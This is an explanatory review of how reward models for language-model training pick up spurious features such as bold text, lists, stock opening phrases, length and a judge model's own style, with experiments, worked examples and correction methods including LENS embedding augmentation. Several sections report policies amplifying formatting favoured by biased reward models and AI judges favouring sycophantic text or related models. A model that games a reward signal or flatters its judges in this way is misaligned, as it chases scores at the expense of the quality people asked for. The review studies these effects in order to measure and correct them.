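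The bias was worse when nothing was done. A reward model trained on the unfiltered data, with no biased pairs added, preferred bold 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. This preference for lists was stronger than the one produced by deliberately adding biased pairs. Changing the training worked better than deletion. Zhang and colleagues gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. In the best version, the preferences fell to 50.5% for bold and 53.0% for lists, with no loss on the hard conversations.

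A reward model can favor some kinds of formatting and disfavor others. Zhang and colleagues also tested existing reward models on links, emojis, exclamation marks and affirmative openings such as "Sure". FsfairX, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on a large mixture of public data, preferred the version with bold text 95.5% of the time and the version with links 64.5% of the time, but it preferred the version with exclamation marks only 28.5% of the time and the version with emojis only 15%.

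A fixed opening phrase can do similar damage. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* adapts a test from earlier work on RRM, a data augmentation method. The researchers tuned a language model to open its answers with "Sure, here is the response:" and built their reward models from it. In the training pairs, they added the phrase to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. In the test pairs, they added it to either response with probability 0.3, so it carried no information about quality.

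The accuracy of a standard reward model fell from 70.6% to 59.2% on test pairs from the same dataset, and from 59.7% to 53.9% on average across four other datasets. The first drop is larger than reliance on the phrase alone would explain. If the draws are independent, the phrase appears in only one of the two responses in 42% of test pairs, and a model that always followed it would get half of those right. If its accuracy on the other pairs were unchanged, its overall accuracy would be about 61.9%. The reward model evidently also became worse at judging pairs where the phrase could make no difference. It may have learned less about quality because the phrase explained so many labels, though the altered starting model could also have contributed.

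CausalRM, the correction proposed in the same work, lost only 1.7 points on the first test and 1.1 on the second. It splits the network's internal vector into two parts, computes the score from one, and trains the other to contain nothing that predicts preference. It is not obvious why this removes the phrase's influence on the score, since the phrase does predict preference in the training data and nothing in the method directly identifies it as spurious. Much of the effect may come from limits on how much information the scoring part can hold. InfoRM, an earlier method that uses such a limit without the split, lost 4.0 points on the first test.

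### From the reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the formatting bias carries over to the policy's responses. They first used best-of-N sampling, in which the reward model with both injected biases chose among N responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As N grew, the share of chosen responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The shares also rose with a reward model trained without the injected pairs, so the injection wasn't the only cause.

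Best-of-N can only select formatting that the policy already produces, but training can make the policy produce more of it. Zhang and colleagues chose a policy that rarely used bold text and compared three ways of training it with the doubly biased reward model. In offline DPO, the reward model ranks one large batch of responses from the original policy. Iterative DPO divides the same prompts into three rounds and collects new responses from the updated policy each time. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the reward model scores new responses throughout training.

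| Policy | Responses with bold | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| After offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| After iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| After PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

When the policy generates new responses during training, its bias can grow with each update. A policy that has learned to use slightly more bold text produces more bold responses for the reward model to favour, and the next update increases its use of bold further. In offline DPO, the responses are fixed from the start. After its first round on a third of the prompts, the iterative policy was already about as biased as the offline policy was after all of them. The effect was much clearer for bold than for lists, where PPO ended only about two points above offline DPO.

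These figures do not isolate the effect of the injected pairs, because the comparison has no iterative or PPO run with an unbiased reward model. An earlier project applied iterative DPO to the same starting policy, using a different reward model and no deliberately injected pairs. The resulting policy used bold text in 41.5% of responses and lists in 48.7%. Ordinary preference data can evidently lead to at least as much bold text as the injected pairs did.

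## What changes when a model also decides which response is better?

When the label depends only on how each response was generated, a good response from the weaker source is never labeled as the better one. An AI judge removes this restriction by reading both responses and picking one, so the source's style no longer has to predict every label. But the judge makes mistakes, and what a reward model learns from those mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern.

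### One error rate, two outcomes

A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with one clearly better response. The better response is longer in 500 pairs and shorter in the other 500. The judge mislabels 100 of the pairs.

| Labels | Correct when the better response is longer | Correct when the better response is shorter | Wins for the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 | 500 of 1,000 |
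| 100 errors, spread evenly | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 500 of 1,000 |
| 100 errors, all favouring the longer response | 500 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 600 of 1,000 |

Suppose the reward model has one feature for quality and one for length. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the best fit gives the better response a 90% chance of winning whatever its length. The weight on quality is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, and the weight on length is zero. The errors make the model less confident but don't change its ranking. Their main drawback is that the model needs more data. When differences in quality are subtle, 10% random errors shrink the measured difference to 80% of its true size, so a reward model needs roughly 1.6 times as many pairs (1/0.8²) to learn it equally well.

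If the errors all favour the longer response, the best-fitting model gives the better response a 100% chance of being preferred when it is longer and 80% when it is shorter. The model can only produce that gap by giving weight to length, and more pairs from the same judge would not change this. If training stops when the first probability reaches 99%, the weights are about 3.0 for quality and 1.6 for length. The better response still ranks first in all 1,000 pairs, so a test on similar pairs would not reveal the problem. But a policy that learned to make its responses longer by twice the usual difference would gain 3.2 points from length alone, enough to outrank a better answer.

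### Order, length and related models

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, a 2026 study of judges that handle images as well as text, lists several known biases. Position bias means that swapping the order of two answers can change the verdict. A judge with length bias favours longer text, and one with verbosity bias does so even when the extra words add no content. AI judges can also favour sycophantic text.

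Position bias is the easiest of these to make harmless, because a reward model scores each response alone and its input doesn't include the order in which the responses were compared. Shuffling that order turns errors from position bias into random noise. But if the stronger model's answer always comes first, the bias systematically favours or penalises that model's style.

A developer can also avoid the comparison by asking the judge to score each response separately. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests both methods with ten language models on summaries and on helpful and harmless dialogue, averaging the pairwise results over both response orders. Separate scoring agreed with human labels more often in all 28 available comparisons. For GPT-4 on harmlessness, agreement was 55.6% with pairwise comparison and 79.1% with separate scoring. Under this averaging,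 a judge that always chose the first response would agree with the human labels 50% of the time, so position bias may explain part of the difference, though the two methods also use different prompts.

Shuffling does not remove length errors or a judge's favour towards related models, because both depend on properties of the response. This favour is hard to measure, since a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of judge panels, therefore treats adjustment for quality as essential. One solution is to compare judges on the same texts. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the win rate a model receives from a judge in its own family and subtracts the win rate it receives from unrelated judges. The difference was small, at 3.80% for a Gemma judge and 2.63% for a Llama judge, and the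 project used a majority vote across judges to reduce it further.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model whose only connection to it is training on text from a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this bias and distinguished three ways in which the model that generates the training data can be related to the judge: the two are the same model, one was made by further training the other or by training on its outputs, or both belong to the same family, such as different versions of GPT.

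In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. They used base models without instruction training, so the students would not already carry another model's style. Pairs of students then answered benchmark questions, and each of the three large models judged their answers.

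The leakage score measures how much better a student does with its related judge than on average across the two judges concerned. If each student won 60% of comparisons with its own judge and 40% with the other, the average would be 50% and the score would be (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. To compare the kinds of relatedness, the researchers used Mistral-7B students and judges from the GPT and Gemini families. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the training data, except in the two inheritance settings. There, Mistral models already trained on GPT-4o's or Gemini's answers wrote the data for new students. The scores were:

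| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator learned from the judge's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator learned from the judge's outputs, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias was not universal. For GPT-4o paired with Llama, the score was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming.

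The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier could identify which of three students had written a text, with 82.4% accuracy. Style seems to be an important part of what it detected. In a follow-up with a newer Gemini judge, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style while keeping the content.

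These experiments study judges and student models and do not train a reward model. In the condition closest to AI-labelled preference data, the large models only picked the better of two existing responses, and the students learned from those picks through DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, much lower than when students copied whole answers but still positive, so a judge's preferences can apparently pass to a student through the labels alone.

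When a dataset includes responses from models related to the judge, the likely risk is that the judge labels too many of them as chosen and the reward model could then learn their style as a sign of quality. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models pick up differences between writers, which makes this plausible. The size of the effect is unknown, since a leakage score does not measure the rate of label errors. Testing the finished policy with the same judge could hide the problem, because the judge would reward the style its labels helped produce.

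### When the judge is itself a reward model

A reward model can also do the labelling. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes early rounds of synthetic data that used a prompted language model as the judge, and later work that explored ranking responses with a reward model trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples.

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) use a preference model to choose the responses as well as label them. They first train a base model on existing preference pairs. For each new prompt, the policy writes N responses, usually 64. The base model picks the best and worst, which become the chosen and rejected responses of a new pair. They then train a new reward model on an equal mixture of old and new pairs.

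Pace and colleagues take extremes because the base model is more likely to be right about a large difference than a small one. They prove that if the base model's probability is never off by more than ε, the new label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as N grows. With ε = 0.1, that means at least 80%.

But a correct label can still teach a spurious feature. Suppose quality and length vary independently across responses, both following a bell curve. The base model's score is quality plus half a point for each unit of length, with both measured in standard deviations. Labelling two random responses and taking the extremes of 64 then give different data:

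| How the pair is chosen | Label is correct | Chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 85% | 65% |
| Best and worst of 64 | Nearly 100% | About 95% |

Taking the extremes makes the labels almost perfect, but it also makes length an almost perfect predictor of the label. The new pairs do little to stop the new reward model from learning the old one's preference for longer responses, because very few of them label the shorter response as better.

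Rare errors can grow even more. Suppose 2% of responses contain some oddity that the base model overrates so badly that a response with it always beats one without it. Two random responses will differ in this oddity about 4% of the time. Among 64 responses, at least one will have it 73% of the time, and the chosen response will then be one that has it. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the error is small for every possible pair, but a real model can be accurate on average and badly wrong about a few responses.

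Pace and colleagues also filter the new pairs. They keep only those with the most confident labels, which would not remove the oddity because the base model is confident about it. They then drop responses that the policy was unlikely to write, which could remove some rare oddities but not a common habit such as padding.

West-of-N raised accuracy on held-out human preferences by up to about 2.3%, compared with about 1% from doubling the human data. It also improved the responses selected by best-of-N and the policies trained by reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that the new pairs contain the policy's own responses, which the reward model will later have to score. The gains were larger when the base model was better. These results show that the benefits can outweigh the inherited errors, but held-out accuracy would not reveal a bias towards length if longer answers also tended to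 win in the human data.

### How often judges agree with people

*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses human labels to guide AI judges rather than relying on the judges' preferences alone. Human annotators first label a set of pairs under a detailed protocol, with help from search engines and language models. A reward model then ranks these pairs. For each pair it ranks wrongly or with low confidence, the pipeline retrieves up to eight similar pairs that nobody has checked. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The pipeline shuffles the order of the responses and combines the models' votes.

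To compare methods, the project relabelled its human-verified pairs in four ways:

| Labelling method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |

People working without language-model tools disagreed with the reference labels on 19% of objective pairs and 24% of subjective ones, so human labels also contain errors. Many of the pairs concerned mathematics, code or specialist facts, which annotators may not know. However, the reference labels came from people who used language-model tools, so they may favour methods that combine people and models.

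In an experiment on the first round of the pipeline, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, while labels from people who followed the full protocol added 3.2. Much of the benefit of human labelling therefore seems to come from checking facts and applying clear criteria, though the finished model still had biases.

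An agreement rate does not show whether the remaining errors are random. The Skywork team noticed strong biases in individual language models, but the table can't show how much of the 25% disagreement came from them. Conflicting labels can also do harm. In early experiments that the team did not quantify, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn spurious features such as text format. If the labels disagree about content but slightly favor one format, format may be the most consistent signal left.

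### Correcting the labels with a human sample

Telling a judge model to be fair may not be enough to remove its bias. When Li and colleagues tried to reduce GPT-4's bias towards models trained on its outputs, prompting barely changed their measure of biased errors, which went from 17.8 to 18.3. Adjusting the judge's outputs using a held-out set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, turn this kind of adjustment into a general method. It needs a large AI-labelled set and a smaller human-labelled set. The AI judge also labels the human set, which reveals where the two disagree. The training loss is then

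corrected loss = AI loss on the large set − (AI loss on the human set − human loss on the human set)

The part in brackets estimates how far the AI labels distort the loss. In the example of 1,000 pairs with errors favouring length, the AI judge chooses the longer response 60% of the time. Suppose people and the judge both label another 200 similar pairs, and people choose the longer response in 100 of them while the judge chooses it in 120. The estimated bias is 10 percentage points, and subtracting it from 60% gives the correct rate of 50%. The standard error is about 2.6 points, compared with 3.5 from the 200 human labels alone, so the biased labels still add information.

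The correction assumes that the prompts in the human-labelled and AI-labelled sets come from the same distribution. The responses may come from different models, in which case the method gives more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble the AI-labelled ones. This weighting only works if the human-labelled set covers every kind of response in the AI-labelled set. If no person has labelled a response containing some new stock phrase, the method can't detect the judge's bias toward that phrase. The correction also assumes that the human labels represent the preferences the developer wants. If the annotators favour padding too, the correction will preserve that preference.

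Xia and colleagues tested the method by planting a bias in each of three judges. Human or stand-in labels made up 20% of the data by default. The table compares ordinary DPO on the mixed labels, corrected DPO, and DPO with clean labels throughout:

| Task and planted bias | Judge's agreement with target labels | Win rate, mixed labels | Win rate, corrected | Win rate, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
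| Film reviews, order | 63.0% | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, length | 63.1% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue, judge's own likely text | 67.1% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction recovered between a quarter and a little over half of the loss caused by the biased labels. The dialogue gain is uncertain because each of those win rates has a margin of about 1.9 points. The target labels in these tests came from models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 for summaries and dialogue, so the results show that the correction partly recovers a chosen model's preferences. The same subtraction should work for a reward model, whose loss has the same form, but this is an inference because the experiments trained policies directly.

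The planted biases also show that an agreement rate reveals little about a judge. These judges agreed with their target labels 63% to 67% of the time, close to the 63% that Skywork found for ordinary language models on subjective pairs.

### What readers respond to

Votes on online answers are another record of what people like, besides annotators' choices. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI preferences with votes on 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. It ranked answers only against others to the same question, because a popular question brings more votes to all its answers. Four AI judges also ranked the answers, and their average correlation with the votes ranged from −0.127 to 0.182, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation.

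The researchers also asked language models to write answers that would get different levels of engagement. When asked for more engagement, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among real answers, this explicit logic had a weak negative association with votes, while emotional appeal and memorable expression had stronger positive ones. A predictor trained on the AI answers ranked other AI answers very accurately (a correlation of 0.947) but failed on real ones (−0.073).

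High engagement doesn't necessarily mean high quality, however, as Banerjee and colleagues' results with Reddit scores suggest. When Zhang and colleagues asked 100 annotators to compare ordinary AI answers with matched real ones, they preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of comparisons. The low correlations therefore don't prove that the judges were wrong, but they do show that the judges consistently preferred visible reasoning. That could become a spurious feature if a judge rewarded the appearance of an argument whether or not it was sound.

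## What happens when pairs are made from embeddings instead of text?

Latent-space synthesis makes new preference pairs by altering the embeddings of pairs that already have labels. Each altered copy keeps the label of the response it came from. Tao, Du and Li developed one such method, LENS, in *Limited Preference Data?*. Because no model writes new responses and no judge compares them, the synthesis cannot introduce a writer's style into the chosen responses or a judge's errors in favour of longer ones, but the copies may inherit any spurious feature in the original pairs.

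### How LENS makes a pair

Suppose the original pair is again about boiling an egg for a firm yolk, with a chosen answer of ten minutes and a rejected answer of three. A language model processes the question and the chosen answer as one text, and LENS keeps the final vector from the model's last layer as the embedding. The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for which this vector has 4,096 numbers. LENS does the same for the question and the rejected answer, so each embedding represents the prompt as well as the response.

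LENS then trains a variational autoencoder (VAE) on the embeddings. An autoencoder consists of two networks: an encoder compresses the input into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from that code. In LENS, the code has 16 numbers. An ordinary encoder gives each input one fixed code. The variational kind, described in the University of Maryland's *Variational Autoencoders (VAEs)*, uses probabilities instead, which allows it to generate new data. For each of the 16 numbers, the encoder produces a mean and a variance, and the decoder works from a random draw. The loss for one embedding e is

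reconstruction error + β · KL(q(z | e) ‖ N(0, I))

Here z is the code, q(z | e) is the normal distribution that the encoder assigns to e, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far that distribution is from a standard normal one. The reconstruction error forces the code to hold information about the embedding. The KL term keeps the codes close together, so a point near a real code should also decode to something plausible.

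An additional term pushes the codes of chosen and rejected responses apart:

−γ · average of W₂(q(z | e⁺), q(z | e⁻))

W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which grows as the two distributions' means or spreads become more different. Because of the minus sign, a larger distance lowers the loss. The weight γ is 0.1 in the main experiments. Chosen and rejected embeddings share every encoder layer except the last, which is separate for each kind and produces its means and variances.

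To make new data, LENS creates several versions of each code by adding zero-mean random noise. It keeps the versions most probable under the VAE's learned distribution and decodes them into new 4,096-dimensional embeddings. A small two-layer reward network then trains on the original and synthetic embeddings with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The language model does not change.

For the egg question, the result is a vector close to the one for the ten-minute answer. It might correspond to the same advice in politer words, advice to boil the egg for nine minutes, or no sentence at all.

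The amount of noise is uncertain. The experimental setup gives 0.01 as the variance (a standard deviation of 0.1), but another part of the appendix gives 0.01 as the standard deviation. The laboratory's code guide, deeplearning-wisc's *VAE Sample Augmentation and Reward Model Training Pipeline (Minimal Reproducible)*, also uses 0.01 as the standard deviation. With 16 dimensions, the typical length of the noise vector is about 0.4 if 0.01 is the variance and 0.04 if it is the standard deviation.

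### Do the new pairs mix prompts?

LENS's rule for forming training pairs combines any chosen embedding, original or synthetic, with any rejected one. As written, the rule doesn't require the two to share a prompt, so the ten-minute egg answer could be paired with a rude reply about a late parcel. With 1,000 original pairs, the full rule would give a million combinations before any noise is added. The augmented datasets were at most eight times the original size, so the experiments probably used only some of these combinations or a narrower rule. The code guide describes the output as "noisy sample pairs", which fits either possibility.

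If recombination pairs responses to different prompts, it changes what the labels mean. Ordinary pairs fix only the gaps between scores for the same prompt, so all the scores for one prompt can shift together, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Pairs that mix prompts prevent these shifts by putting the responses to all prompts on one scale.

Pairing responses to different prompts is legitimate if someone has compared them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* finds no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to one prompt. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, annotators label more accurately across prompts, because the differences in quality are larger on average and so easier to see. But when the embedding of a chosen response is paired with that of a rejected response to another prompt, nobody has compared the two. Suppose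 the chosen response to each prompt is better than the rejected one by one unit, while the average quality of responses varies between prompts with a standard deviation of one unit. If those averages are normally distributed, about 24% of the mixed pairs will have the worse response labelled as chosen.

These errors may do little harm in practice, because best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and a reward network can fit mixed pairs by learning to subtract the typical quality for each prompt. Mixing could even weaken some spurious features. It widens the spread of any feature that varies between prompts, but leaves each feature's average difference unchanged if every chosen embedding is paired with every rejected one. In the linear theory, a wider spread with the same average means a smaller weight. Length varies a lot between prompts, so its weight might fall, but the weight on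 quality would fall too if quality varies as much.

### Results with 1,000 original pairs

Tao, Du and Li tested LENS on two datasets of human preferences: HH-RLHF, which covers helpful and harmless dialogue, and TL;DR, which covers summaries of Reddit posts. They drew 1,000 original pairs from each. To evaluate each reward model, they used it to select the best of 16 responses to each test prompt (best-of-N). They then scored the selected responses with a gold reward model from the Skywork project, a stronger reward model used as a stand-in for true quality.

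In the main text-based methods, the base model wrote new responses, another reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom responses became a new pair. The ranking model had been trained on the complete datasets, each with more than 100,000 pairs, so the text methods had access to far more preference information than LENS did.

| Source of new pairs and type of reward model | HH-RLHF, original pairs only | HH-RLHF, eightfold data | TL;DR, original pairs only | TL;DR, eightfold data |
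|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, all weights trained | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| Text, small network on embeddings | 1.43 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings drawn from a fitted normal distribution | 1.43 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| LENS | 1.43 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |

LENS beat the best text method by 0.27 on HH-RLHF and 0.25 on TL;DR. The spread over three runs was 0.12 and 0.07. The comparison with the small network trained on text-based pairs is fairer because the reward models are of the same type, and LENS leads by more there, with margins of 0.47 and 0.37. LENS also scored higher with five other base models at fourfold augmentation, including Qwen-2.5-14B, where it scored 2.05 against 1.74 for text.

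LENS's synthetic pairs contain only the original 1,000 labels, the structure that the VAE finds in the embeddings, and random noise, so these gains cannot come from new judgements. A plausible explanation is that the copies train the reward network to give similar scores to responses with similar codes, which stops it from fitting accidental details of individual embeddings. Adding noise directly to the 4,096 numbers barely helped, so the directions in which the embeddings vary seem to matter.

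The method also takes less compute than generating text. For eightfold augmentation on HH-RLHF, generation took 0.2 hours instead of 3.6, and the whole process took 0.4 hours instead of 5.2 on one A100 GPU. The VAE has about 0.5 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for the model that wrote the text. However, LENS still needs the large model to compute the original embeddings and to embed every response that the finished reward model scores.

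Tao, Du and Li also used the reward models to select training examples for language models. When GPT-4 compared the resulting language models, the one trained on examples selected with the LENS reward model won 61% of comparisons, and the one that relied on the reward model trained on text-based pairs won 39%. This supports the gold scores, though a gold model and an AI judge can both share a bias with the reward model under test.

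### Settings that make the copies too similar or too easy

The amount of noise has a large effect on the gold score. At fourfold augmentation on HH-RLHF, the score was 1.63 with a noise variance of 0.001, 1.96 with 0.01 and 1.51 with 1.0. Copies made with very little noise add almost nothing to the originals, while those made with too much probably stop resembling real responses, and their inherited labels may no longer be correct.

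Similarly, raising the divergence weight γ from 0 to 0.1 improved the reward model, while values of 0.5 and 1.0 made it worse. Tao, Du and Li suggest that strong separation makes chosen and rejected embeddings so easy to tell apart that the reward network has little to learn from them.

The separate final layers for chosen and rejected responses may cause a related problem, because one layer can add a constant to every chosen code while the other subtracts it from every rejected code. This increases the distance between the two groups regardless of the responses' content. The reconstruction error limits this shift but may not eliminate it. If some of it remains in the decoded embeddings, the reward network could learn to detect the shift instead of quality. Real responses never pass through these layers, so detecting the shift would not help score them.

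*Limited Preference Data?* did not test for such a trace. Its comparison of VAE designs shows that the separate layers matter a great deal, however:

| VAE design | Gold score |
|---|---|
| Separate networks for chosen and rejected embeddings | 1.35 |
| Shared networks with separate final layers | 1.96 |
| Everything shared | 1.47 |

Without synthetic data, the score was 1.43, so fully separate networks did harm. A strong trace could explain this, but so could the smaller amount of training data each network received. Full sharing gave almost no benefit. The separate layers evidently helped the reward model overall, so any trace they left was too weak to cancel their advantages. It might even point partly in the direction of real quality.

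### What the theorems promise

One theorem concerns the order of each synthetic pair. Let r* be the best reward function of the chosen type for the original distribution of pairs, meaning the one with the lowest expected Bradley-Terry loss. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

r*(ê⁺) − r*(ê⁻) ≥ r*(e⁺) − r*(e⁻) − 2Lᵣ(L_g t + ε)^α

The left side is the score gap in the synthetic pair. The right side is the gap in the original pair minus an allowance for error. t bounds the length of the noise vector, L_g bounds how much the decoder can magnify the noise, and ε is the largest reconstruction error. Lᵣ and α bound how sharply r* can change between nearby embeddings. With 16 dimensions and δ = 0.05, t is about 6.4 times the standard deviation of the noise.

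If the original gap is larger than the allowance, the synthetic chosen embedding still scores higher. This result applies only to a synthetic pair made from one original pair, not to pairs that recombine different prompts.

Tao, Du and Li checked the order of the synthetic pairs using a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs as a stand-in for r*. Its scores matched the original order for 93.9% of the synthetic pairs, and the average score gap fell slightly, from 2.86 to 2.64. By this measure, about 6% of the pairs changed order, which is a modest amount of label noise.

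The other theorem is meant to show that the additional pairs reduce the reward model's error. It measures error as the difference between the expected loss of the trained model and that of r*. For N original pairs and an augmented set k times as large, the proof compares upper limits on the two errors. The augmented limit divided by the original one is

√(1/k) + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · N^(1/2 − p)

The square root shrinks as synthetic pairs reduce sampling error. The other term is the bias introduced by the VAE, which depends on a constant, ρ, and on p, the rate at which the VAE's reconstruction error falls as N grows. For large k, the ratio approaches ρN^(1/2 − p), so augmentation can guarantee an improvement only if this quantity is below 1.

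According to the theorem, this happens when N exceeds a threshold, estimated from the experiments at about 66 original pairs. But the proof has an inequality reversed. The estimated p is 0.26, so the exponent 1/2 − p is positive and the quantity rises with N. The condition therefore holds only below about 66 pairs. With the estimated constants and 1,000 original pairs, the ratio approaches 1.92, so the guaranteed limit on the error almost doubles.

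Reversing the inequality would not fully fix the argument, because a lower upper bound on the error does not prove a lower error, and the formula treats noisy copies as independent new pairs. But the measured gains don't depend on the theorem. LENS raised the gold score from 0.68 to 0.93 with only 100 original pairs and still helped with up to 50,000.

### How a spurious feature survives

In the theorem about order, the standard for synthetic pairs is r*, the function that best predicts the original labels. It need not be the best measure of quality. If a spurious feature helps predict those labels, r* will depend on it, and preserving its scores will help preserve that feature's influence.

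Suppose that in the original pairs, the chosen response exceeds the rejected one by an average of 1.0 in quality and 0.4 in a marker, such as warmth of tone. Adding noise to an original pair changes the marker difference to

synthetic difference = original difference + noise in chosen − noise in rejected

Both noise terms have a mean of zero, so the average stays at 0.4. The average quality difference also stays at 1.0, no matter how many copies there are.

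The weights also depend on the spread of the differences. In the table below, the original differences have a standard deviation of 1 and vary independently. Where there is noise, it adds 1 to the variance of the difference. The weights come from the same straight-line approximation as before, with β = 1.

| Synthetic pairs | Weight on quality | Weight on marker |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.93 | 0.37 |
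| Equal noise in both features | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Noise in the marker only | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Noise in quality only | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Quality information lost, marker kept | 0 | 0.69 |

Equal noise shrinks both weights by the same proportion, so the marker still has 40% as much influence as quality. The marker's relative influence would fall if the noise mainly affected the marker and rise if it mainly affected quality. LENS does not control which of these happens.

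The VAE may also lose information unevenly when it compresses 4,096 numbers into 16. It keeps what helps rebuild the embedding, and a change in overall tone may affect the embedding more than a change in boiling time from ten minutes to three. The divergence term also encourages the VAE to keep whatever separates chosen from rejected responses, including a marker. The final row of the table is an extreme case, in which the code keeps the tone and drops the boiling time.

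All of this is inferred from the method and the linear theory, but a real decoder is nonlinear, so even zero-mean noise can shift the average of a decoded feature. The main experiments measure gold scores, not spurious features, so they cannot show whether LENS strengthens, weakens or preserves those features.

Copies also repeat patterns that arose by chance. Suppose one response in each of 100 original pairs carries a marker unrelated to quality. The marked response will win half the time on average, but the standard error is 5 percentage points, so 58 wins would not be very surprising. Adding 700 independent pairs would probably bring the win rate back towards 50%, whereas adding seven noisy copies of each original pair would leave it near 58%.

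### The nearest direct test

No published study appears to have tested LENS for spurious features. The closest evidence comes from Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They trained small reward networks on embeddings and on the codes of a VAE, using data with known spurious features, but did not generate synthetic pairs.

In one dataset, users asked a question and suggested an answer. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred responses when the user's suggestion was correct, and to 20% of the rejected responses when it was wrong. They then varied how well the phrase predicted the label in the test data. For a network trained on embeddings from BERT, an older and much smaller language model, the lowest accuracy was 0.47, about the same as random scores. In another dataset, the training data had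 positive shoe reviews that mentioned colour and negative ones that mentioned size. When the researchers changed this association, the lowest accuracy fell to 0.31.

CARD, the proposed correction, uses a VAE that divides its code into two parts. It needs a label for the suspected feature and penalises any statistical dependence between that label and one part of the code. The reward model then trains on that part alone. Worst accuracy rose to 0.63 on the dataset with the agreeing phrase and to 0.60 on the shoe reviews.

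The comparison most relevant to LENS is between two reward models trained on the same VAE code for the shoe reviews. The one trained on the whole code had an average bias of 0.42, where zero is best. The one trained only on the part that CARD had separated from the spurious feature had a bias of 0.15. Compressing responses with a VAE therefore did not by itself remove the spurious feature.

The whole code gave a worst accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.31 for the network trained directly on embeddings, so compression may still have reduced the harm. It is unclear how far this result transfers to LENS. CARD's decoder reconstructs text, and its VAE was trained with information about the spurious feature. LENS uses no such information and explicitly separates chosen from rejected codes.

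### Inspecting a pair that nobody can read

A developer can read a sample of text pairs and notice that the chosen responses often begin with the same phrase. A program can count lists, exclamation marks and words. These features aren't directly visible in an embedding, where tone or length usually affects many of the 4,096 numbers and a single number rarely has an obvious meaning.

Translating synthetic embeddings into text would help only if the translation were reliable. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct text from a language model's internal vectors and aims to reduce hallucinations, meaning details the vector does not support. A synthetic embedding may not correspond to any text at all, and the translator could still produce a fluent sentence that hides this.

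A probe is a more limited but clearer check. Fein and colleagues build one by embedding two groups of responses that differ in a chosen feature, averaging each group, and subtracting one average from the other. For expressions of uncertainty, responses in one group contain "The answer is", while those in the other add that the speaker is not entirely sure. The result is a direction in the embedding space, and an embedding's position along it indicates how strongly the feature is present.

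Fein and colleagues use a reward model's final internal vector, just before the score, and *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) studies the same kind of vector. LENS uses the corresponding vector from an ordinary language model, so a developer could train a probe on such vectors from real text and use it to measure the gap between the average positions of synthetic chosen and rejected embeddings. Comparing this gap with the one in the original pairs would show whether synthesis had increased it.

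Such probes can only test for features the developer already suspects, and the VAE may distort the direction that represents the feature. Fein and colleagues corrected biases related to length, uncertainty and position by removing a single direction, but this did not work well for sycophancy or for preferences between the styles of particular models. Finding no gap in sycophancy with a probe would therefore not be strong evidence that the pairs are free of it.

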